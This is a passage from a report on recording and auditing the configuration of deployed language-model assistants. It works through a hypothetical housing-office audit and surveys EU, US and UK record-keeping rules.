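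Afdideh and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a vocabulary for describing changes, with a separate entry for each layer of adaptation. In their example, a hospital writes in its change log that the model "was fine-tuned" on recent data to improve performance and incorporate new guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the original weights changed, or whether the guidelines were added to the weights or to a document collection.

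Their rewritten entry lists an adapter, which leaves the original weights frozen, separately from an update to the retrieved guidelines. For each, it gives the mechanism, purpose, data, duration, share of the model affected and type of model. They would also document a quarterly update to the guidelines as a recurring change, even though it alters no weights. The taxonomy leaves out filters and human review, so the office would have to add its own entries for them.

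| | Audit trail | Release baseline | Layer taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | An event | A complete set of fixed versions | One adaptation of the model or its input |
| Best at showing | Who did what, and in what order | Which versions ran together | What kind of change an update was |
| Main drawback | The auditor has to piece the configuration together from many events | Staff have to describe every part and its links | It is a vocabulary, with no log or store of versions |
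| Tested so far | A working Python library and an example log | A Python implementation, run on 27 scenarios in each of three agent frameworks | Worked examples only |

None of the three has had a reported trial in a working organisation. The bank and the clinic that Ojewale and colleagues describe are invented. Quessadda-Vial ran nine impact tests five times each and got identical results every time, but the configuration had only 11 parts. The software reproduces the configuration and its status, not the text that a model writes. None of the papers measured whether auditors reach better or faster conclusions with these records.

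The proposals work well together. A small office should start with the baseline, because the bundle number stored with each reply is useful only if it leads to a full list of parts. The office can then add the event log and use the taxonomy's distinctions in its change notes. Commercial monitoring tools may meet some of these needs. Quessadda-Vial compared five and found that all of them kept prompt versions and run records, but none offered a fixed baseline for the whole configuration.

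### A short record for the housing office

The housing office's record for an invented bundle might begin like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bundle | 14, replacing 13 |
| Live from | 2 November 2026, 07:00, for all website users |
| Approved use | Repair enquiries only |
| Changes | Shorter replies; three retrieved passages instead of five |
| Complete-bundle test | 400 cases; correct deadlines fell from 86% to 85% (95% interval for the change, −3.9 to +1.9 points) |
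| Way back | Bundle 13 with current documents, last practised on 28 October |

The next table identifies each part, and gives only the first characters of each hash.

| Part | Version | Hash | Owner | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hosted model dated 15 September | Provider supplies none | Digital manager | Head of housing, 12 October |
| Prompt | 9 | 7c1e… | Web editor | Repairs manager, 30 October |
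| Retrieval | Index 31, hybrid search, three passages | b40a… | Policy officer | Repairs manager, 30 October |
| Filter | 4, threshold 0.80 | 19df… | Digital manager | Head of housing, 12 October |
| Adapter | None since bundle 11 | None | Digital manager | Head of housing, 5 October |
| Runtime settings | 6, medium reasoning effort | e2b7… | Digital manager | Head of housing, 12 October |
| Review rules | 5, an officer approves every reply to a home with a baby | 530c… | Repairs manager | Head of housing, 12 October |

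The last table gives the reasons and the evidence.

| Part | Reason | Test result | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider was retiring the old one | Correct deadlines rose from 84% to 86% | Provider's own instructions unknown |
| Prompt | Tenants found replies too long | Typical length fell from 120 words to 70 | Not tested in Vietnamese |
| Retrieval | To cut the cost of each reply by a fifth | Tested only as part of the complete bundle | Only nine test cases mention a baby |
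| Filter | Version 3 blocked questions about repair duties | Wrongful blocks fell from 6% to 1% | Only 20 harmful test cases |
| Adapter | The last one reproduced an old deadline | Old deadline absent from 50 reruns | House style is less consistent |
| Runtime settings | High effort doubled the waiting time | No significant loss on 400 cases | A loss of a few points could go unnoticed |
| Review rules | A wrong deadline could leave a baby in the cold | Officers caught 12 of 20 planted errors | Screen shows one passage, not the full policy |

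The last column is the most useful to an auditor. It records that few tests involved babies and that the reviewing officer could not see the whole policy, which suggests how a wrong deadline could reach a family with a newborn.

### Auditing one disputed answer

Suppose the tenant received the disputed reply on 9 November. An audit might go as follows, again with invented results.

The auditor finds the bundle by its number, 14, in the log entry for the reply, then recalculates the hashes of the saved files and checks the event log for changes that day. The date alone might not have identified the bundle, because during a gradual release some tenants would still have received replies from the old one.

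The auditor can also recover the tenant's message and the three passages that the search returned from the log. The passages cover the general three-day rule, how to relight a boiler, and how to complain, but the clause about children under one is missing. The message that reached the model mentions the newborn, so the software had not dropped that part of the conversation.

The auditor reruns the case by sending the saved input to bundle 14 twenty times, without a new search. The assistant gives the wrong deadline, "three working days", in 17 runs and passes the enquiry to an officer in the other three. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong deadlines is about 64% to 95%, so the disputed answer was typical of this configuration. The wording will vary between runs, so the auditor compares the deadlines rather than the full replies.

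If no rerun had matched, the complaint could still have been true. If a configuration gives an answer 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that the answer won't appear in 20 runs. The auditor would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

**The auditor swaps one part at a time.** Bundle 14 introduced two changes, so the auditor reverses each separately, then adds the suspect change to the old bundle. The tests that change the number of passages need a new search of the saved index.

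| Configuration, 20 runs each | "24 hours" | "Three working days" | Passed to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 14 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Bundle 14 with the old prompt | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Bundle 14 with five passages | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Bundle 13 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Bundle 13 with three passages | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The clause about babies ranked fourth in the search results, so cutting the number of retrieved passages from five to three removed it. The cut produced the error with both the old and new prompts, so the new prompt did not cause it.

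**Checking what the reviewer saw.** The rules required an officer to approve the reply, and the log shows that one did so nine seconds after opening it. The officer's screen displayed only the general rule. The officer could have looked up the full policy, but nothing on the screen indicated an exception.

One hasty approval may be an exception, so the auditor should also look at the officer's other cases and those of colleagues. In Ojewale and colleagues' hypothetical clinical case, people investigating missed follow-up care also want to know how often clinicians accepted the assistant's drafts with few edits.

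The auditor can now answer all five questions. The repairs manager approved using fewer passages to save money, relying on a test with only nine relevant cases. The office had not given its reviewer the clause needed to catch the error. The event log alone would have shown only that the error came after the change, and the evidence of cause comes from the swaps. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail records the order of events but not their causes.

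### What the auditor cannot find out

The swaps worked because the fault was in something the office controlled. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which the provider, the deployer and the user each add instructions without seeing all of the others' instructions. Suppose bundle 13 had passed its tests in October but gave the wrong deadline when the auditor reran it in December with the same saved input. The auditor would suspect a change on the provider's side but could not confirm it. The office's daily test questions might show when the behaviour changed, but not what caused it. Asking the model to recite its hidden instructions wouldn't confirm the cause either, because it may refuse or make them up.

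Providers could help auditors without publishing everything. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could release a signed reference to a confidential file, with the file's version number and hash. If the hash was the same in November and December, the auditor would know that the provider had declared the same instructions both times, but would still have to trust that the declared file was the one in use. Mushkani similarly asks providers for stable identifiers and change logs.

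Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the provider can rerun the case. Sending the saved input to the model's successor shows only what the successor does. If the successor also gives the general deadline whenever the clause is missing, that somewhat supports the retrieval explanation, but it does not show how often the old model made the mistake. The best remaining evidence is the old model's saved test results.

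An office that learns its model will be retired should therefore rerun every open complaint before then, including the swaps, and save the results. Anthropic gave two months' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an office could not rerun a complaint that arrived in the third month. An office that runs downloaded weights can keep them, along with the software that served them and a note of the hardware, since the software and hardware can both affect the output.

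### Publishing prompts or keeping them secret

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential. According to the review by Neumann and colleagues, the main reasons are to protect proprietary information, preserve safety rules and make it harder for attackers to slip instructions into the model's input (prompt injection). A housing office has few trade secrets, but its prompt might reveal how the office identifies suspected fraud.

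*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey of 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. It also describes how Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went, within months, from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. Without the published text, a user might have noticed more refusals but could not have known that the company had changed the rule.

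Secrecy is also unreliable, because online communities extract and share prompts. An office should assume that a determined user can obtain anything in its prompt, and keep passwords and fraud thresholds in ordinary software that the model can't read.

A published prompt shows what its author intended, but the model may not follow it. The review covered 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. It warns that regulating prompt text may create a "false sense of control". A tenant who reads "give the deadline for this household" can object to the instruction or ask why the assistant ignored it, but only tests can show how often the assistant follows it.

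Mushkani goes further than disclosure and proposes that public bodies maintain prompts as commons, in a shared repository to which affected communities contribute. Each prompt would have a record of which group wrote it, the area it covers, the value it is meant to serve, the contributors' consent, its licence and its history. The repository could operate under one of three sets of rules:

- **Open:** any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe material.
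- **Curated:** a maintainer reviews each prompt, and a release has to represent a minimum range of groups and areas.
- **Veto-enabled:** named organisations can also block a release until a time-limited review decides whether to accept, change or reject it.

In a small pilot, community groups and others in a large North American city wrote 443 prompts, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317 through paraphrases and new scenarios. One model then judged 50 short dilemmas about streets and public space. It could put vehicles first, put walking, cycling, transit and access first, or choose a compromise. It chose a compromise in 24% of cases with one author's prompt and in 48–52% with prompts from the shared collections. Twelve raters scored how acceptable the answers were to their own groups. The average score was 4.35 out of 7 with the single author's prompt and 5.48 with the collection that allowed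 vetoes.

The pilot shows that the choice of prompts can change a model's priorities, but it provides much less evidence about how best to govern prompts. Compromise was about equally common under all three sets of rules, so most of the change in priorities probably came from replacing the single author's prompt. Mushkani acknowledges that a compromise is not always the better decision. Problems took an average of 5.6 hours to fix under a veto and 30.5 hours under open rules, but the incidents were synthetic and the times depended on assumptions about the workflow.

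A commons is most useful for prompts that involve a choice of priorities, such as how to weigh parking against wheelchair access in a consultation summary. It is less useful for the boiler deadline, because the council has already set the policy and the prompt only has to make the assistant apply it correctly. Well-organised groups could also dominate a commons. Mushkani would counter this risk with rules on representation, minority vetoes and public records of the discussion.

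To address the security objection, Mushkani suggests publishing each prompt's origin, licence and change history, and either restricting the text to authorised reviewers or redacting it before release. The housing office could be more open. It should publish its main prompt, a list of indexed policies and its change log, and show any fraud-related material only to auditors. The release software should publish the prompt automatically, so the public version always matches the one in use.

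### Full logs, privacy and cost

The audit above depended on the tenant's full message, the passages, the draft and what the officer saw. Those records can include an address, a child's age and details of a family's health, so a complete log is a serious privacy risk. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal content, preferring metadata to raw text and redacting what remains. Their Python library stores hashes of requests and replies, with an optional short preview.

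Hashes alone would not have been enough for this audit. A hash can confirm that a saved message is genuine, but nobody can recover the message from the hash and rerun it. The office therefore needs two stores. The audit trail can hold times, bundle numbers, passage identifiers and hashes, and can be open to most auditors. A restricted store holds the conversations, and staff open it only for a complaint or an approved sample.

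Separate stores also let the office delete a tenant's message without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only a hash of the message. However, hashing a short message such as "yes, I'm pregnant" gives little protection, because anyone with the hash can hash likely messages and look for a match. The software should add a long random value to each message before hashing it, keep that value in the restricted store, and delete it with the message.

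For a small service, storage costs very little. If the office handles 200 conversations a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's full log is about 1.5 gigabytes. A bank with 5 million conversations a day would produce about 36 terabytes a year. The bank could save space by storing passage identifiers instead of copies of the passages, if it keeps every version of the index. Finding the relevant entries is harder at that scale, and Ojewale and colleagues note that organisations with millions of records will need software to search them and find anomalies.

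The office can keep every conversation for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, subject to the law, and then delete all but the disputed ones and a small sample with personal details removed. This is a better compromise than keeping full records for a random 5% of conversations, which would save money and reduce the privacy risk but leave the auditor without the input for 95% of disputed replies. The configuration records and the audit trail contain much less about tenants, so the office can keep these records longer.

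The logs also contain information about staff. The nine-second approval was relevant to this complaint, but the same data would let a manager rank officers by speed, which might encourage the hasty approvals the office wants to prevent. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. The office should decide in advance who may see individual review times and for what purpose, and log every use of the restricted store, including the auditor's.

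## What laws and standards require to be recorded

An auditor would like every organisation to keep the record described in the last section, but the law requires only parts of it, for some systems and in some places. Many of the strictest duties have not taken effect yet.

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), contains the most detailed record-keeping duties. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of these duties to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose. Annex III lists the purposes, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance.

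Suppose the housing office is in the EU. Its repairs assistant is probably not high-risk, because it only answers questions. An assistant that assesses whether a family qualifies for emergency housing almost certainly is.

### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

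| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
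| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems with a high-risk purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act's duties to document and log high-risk systems therefore do not yet apply, but data protection law and other rules may already require some of the same records.

A system already on the market when its duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the test explained below. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore lose its exemption in 2029 because its supplier added video analysis. A complete record of the 2027 configuration would be the best evidence that nothing significant had changed. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has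 not changed.

The Omnibus also names several configuration choices, which is unusual in EU law. A recital about the new bans lists refusal training, safe prompt design and content filters among possible safeguards. The list applies only to those bans, and a recital creates no duty by itself.

### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must record

The Act uses "provider" more broadly than earlier sections of this report do. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A housing office that builds an assistant on a rented model is therefore the system's provider as well as its deployer. The company that rents out the model is only the model's provider.

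Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which bind the system's provider. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's duties.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11, technical documentation | System provider | A file that shows how the system meets the rules, written before launch and kept up to date |
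| Article 12, logs | System provider | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life |
| Article 13, instructions for use | System provider | The system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, planned changes and oversight measures, and how to interpret the logs |
| Article 14, human oversight | System provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| Article 26, use | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent reviewers with authority and support, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |

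The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of the technical file, but it doesn't mention prompts, retrieval, adapters or filters by name. Most of them fit under broader headings:

- The file must explain how the provider used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from other companies. This would cover an adapter.
- It must give the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, which would include the important lines of a prompt.
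- It must describe how the software components feed into one another, so a search index and a filter both belong in it.
- It must assess the human oversight that the system needs. This is the only one of the five choices that the annex names directly.

Annex IV also requires the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, its accuracy for specific groups, changes made during its life, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A good configuration record would supply much of this. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

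The logging duty is vaguer. Logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but for most systems the Act does not list what each entry must contain. A provider could record times and error codes but not the retrieved passages, and an auditor could not have traced the wrong boiler deadline to the search settings from those records alone. If logs are kept for only six months, they may also be gone by the time a tenant complains.

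Deployers who control a system's input data must ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output, so this duty probably extends to a document index. If so, leaving a withdrawn policy in the index would be a legal as well as a practical problem. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and alert the supplier and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

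### When a change creates new duties

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

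The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including the technical file and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the rules. The original supplier must give the deployer documents, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An organisation should check the contract for such a statement before it builds anything.

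A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. This wording leaves a lot of room for argument. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cutoff, using controls that the supplier provided. Those changes will alter who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same.

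The next table applies the test to four hypothetical changes. In each one, the office alters an assistant for judging emergency housing applications after the supplier has assessed it.

| Change | Probably routine | Probably substantial | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Shorter explanations | An instruction to recommend evictions as well | New wording that changes how many families qualify |
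| New document index | The latest edition of the same policy, updated as planned | Police records added as evidence | A new search method that changes accuracy |
| Small adapter | Planned retraining on similar data, within tested limits | Training on decisions from a different service | Retraining that makes results worse for one group |
| Removal of review | None | The assistant rejects families without an officer | Whether a change in staffing is a change to the "AI system" |

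These are applications of the test, not rulings. Schnurr suggests that changes that may affect compliance include revised prompts that unlock new capabilities, extra data sources, fine-tuning on different data, reconfigured filters and changes to human oversight. The paper received support or input from members of the think tank CERRE, including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in what the test covers. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its own guidelines.

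Removing review is the easiest case to decide in practice, despite the doubt in the last column. If the instructions for use require an officer to check each rejection, the office would breach Article 26 by removing that check, whether or not the change counted as substantial.

A supplier can avoid much of the uncertainty by planning for changes. It might state in the original assessment that staff will update the policy index every week, and that each new version must pass the same 400 test cases before release. Because the supplier planned for updates within those limits, they should not count as substantial changes. But a broad plan takes more work to test at the start, and readers would learn almost nothing about the system's risks from a plan that allowed any prompt and any document.

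Draft Commission guidance on a similar test in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, focuses on whether a software update introduces or increases risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The office could reasonably ask the same question until the AI guidelines arrive. If a change is substantial, the office may not have to repeat every test, because the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr describes, does not require new tests for aspects that the change does not affect.

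The test applies to one system at a time, so it can miss problems that a change in one system causes in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's surgical risk score feeds a second system that triggers alarms on the ward. The supplier of the first system updates it as planned and improves its accuracy. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has substantially modified either system. A record of which components depend on which would at least show the hospital what to retest.

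#### The threshold for modified models

Fine-tuning may also make the deployer the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Act sets no threshold for this, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines set it at one third of the computation used to train the original model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

Training a small adapter takes far less computation than the threshold. The computation for a given model grows roughly in line with the number of training tokens, so if the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, full fine-tuning would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. If the office trains on 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each and goes through them twice, it processes 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of that number.

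A deployer that rents a model usually can't find out how much computation its training took. For most models, the guidelines then substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A common estimate for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

With 100 billion parameters and 4 million tokens, this gives 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, still more than 10,000 times below the substitute threshold.

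An adapter far below the threshold can still be a substantial modification under the high-risk rules if it makes the housing system less accurate for disabled applicants. The threshold concerns duties for models, so it does not affect the duties for systems in Article 25.

#### Changes of purpose without a technical change

An organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider because this purpose is high-risk.

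The position is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. Staff still rank the candidates, but a summary that leaves out a qualification can affect the ranking. The Act allows a provider to classify some systems as not high-risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment, but the provider must document its reasons. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A very high threshold would let organisations escape the rules by describing any assistant as preparatory. Until the guidelines settle the matter, the company should prohibit this use in its staff policy or record it and assess the risk.

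### The United States

US rules on AI records apply to particular buyers, industries and places. Federal procurement rules come closest to regulating configuration. A July 2025 executive order restricts federal agencies to language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Neumann and colleagues' review of prompt governance, a supplier may show that it meets the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

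A December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, turned the order into guidance. The minimum disclosure is mainly model, system or data cards. Depending on the planned use, an agency may also ask about training, evaluations, controls such as system prompts and content filters, and changes made by another company. The memorandum therefore covers cases where several companies each add instructions to the same model. But according to Neumann and colleagues, it doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether a disclosed prompt works, or to record how the prompt changes.

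Banks have a longer history of documenting models. SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called for banks to keep an inventory of their models and document each one well enough for an outsider to understand it. It also called for them to justify how they customised a supplier's model and analyse cases in which staff overrode its results. Much of this suits language models, though the guidance predates them. A bank should ask its supervisor which current guidance covers them.

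Some city and state rules focus on decisions about people. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, a published summary of the audit, and a notice to applicants. The audit compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, but doesn't require a record of prompts or documents. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can bring a tool under the law by giving its score more weight. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

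The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, covers large technology companies, and creates no record-keeping duty for an organisation that only uses one of their models. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may eventually produce evidence that an organisation using the models could request.

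### The UK and international standards

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records about the tools that government bodies use. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Central government departments have to use it as a matter of policy, while councils are only encouraged to. A British housing office could therefore publish a record voluntarily. The template has fields for who owns the tool, how it works, what data it uses and what part people play in decisions, but it doesn't require a full version history.

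The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, is more explicit about prompts. Neumann and colleagues quote its advice to document "models, data sets and system prompts". They found only eight government documents worldwide that discuss system prompts in substance. In another of the eight, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency commits to change controls for the prompts, models and data in a trial of language models that evaluate procurement applications.

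Two general standards can help an organisation decide what to record. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 companion document on generative AI recommends recording how an organisation has adapted a pre-trained model, for example through fine-tuning or retrieval augmentation.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets it. It requires risk assessments, impact assessments and documented procedures. Its controls include event logs and technical documentation, but an organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason. Certification covers the organisation's management system, not the accuracy of particular answers, such as the boiler deadline the assistant gives.

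An ISO certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Only "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write for the Act, give a legal presumption of compliance. These bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

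### Which choices each instrument covers

In this table, "named" means the instrument or its official guidance mentions the choice directly. "Implied" means a broader requirement probably includes it.

| Instrument | Prompt | Retrieval | Safety tuning and filters | Fine-tuning | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Model specification in the EU's code for general-purpose models | Named | Omitted | Implied | Omitted | Omitted |
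| US federal procurement memorandum | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Omitted |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Implied |
| UK transparency standard | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| NIST framework and its generative AI companion | Implied | Named | Named | Named | Named |
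| ISO/IEC 42001 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |

The EU code in the second row is a voluntary way for model providers to meet their duties under the Act. For the most advanced models, it calls for evaluators to receive a specification that includes the system prompt and the topics the model should refuse. Neumann and colleagues note that the code does not require version numbers for prompts, a log of changes or a new evaluation after an edit, so the specification could soon be out of date. The White House accord is not in the table because its standards are still to come.

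Older laws and standards tend to name human review, while several recent ones name the prompt. A deployer that recorded only what its regulator names could easily leave out the document index, which caused the wrong deadline in the audit example. It is safer to keep one complete record and mark which entries satisfy each rule.

### Paperwork without scrutiny

Critics object that these duties produce documents nobody tests. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It would expect a named reviewer with the power to decide, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Most medium-sized companies also have a data retention policy, but they often can't show that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

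Evidence on compliance is limited, because the EU's main duties have not begun. The best evidence comes from New York, where Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. New York's law leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law or had no covered tool.

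The EU rules could have the same weakness, since a provider may decide for itself that a system only does preparatory work. But the EU checks are stronger, because the provider has to document that decision and register the system, and an authority can demand the assessment and overrule it. How well these checks work will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff to review the assessments.

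Public registers can also still have few entries after publication becomes mandatory. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that government bodies had published only 33 records under the transparency standard by January 2025, about a year after it became mandatory for central departments.

Without records, nobody could have found the cause of the wrong boiler deadline, but the critics are right that a long file can be worthless. As a simple check, someone from another department could pick a real reply at random once a month and try to answer the auditor's five questions about it. If that takes more than a day, the office should repair the record before a regulator or a tenant's lawyer asks for it.
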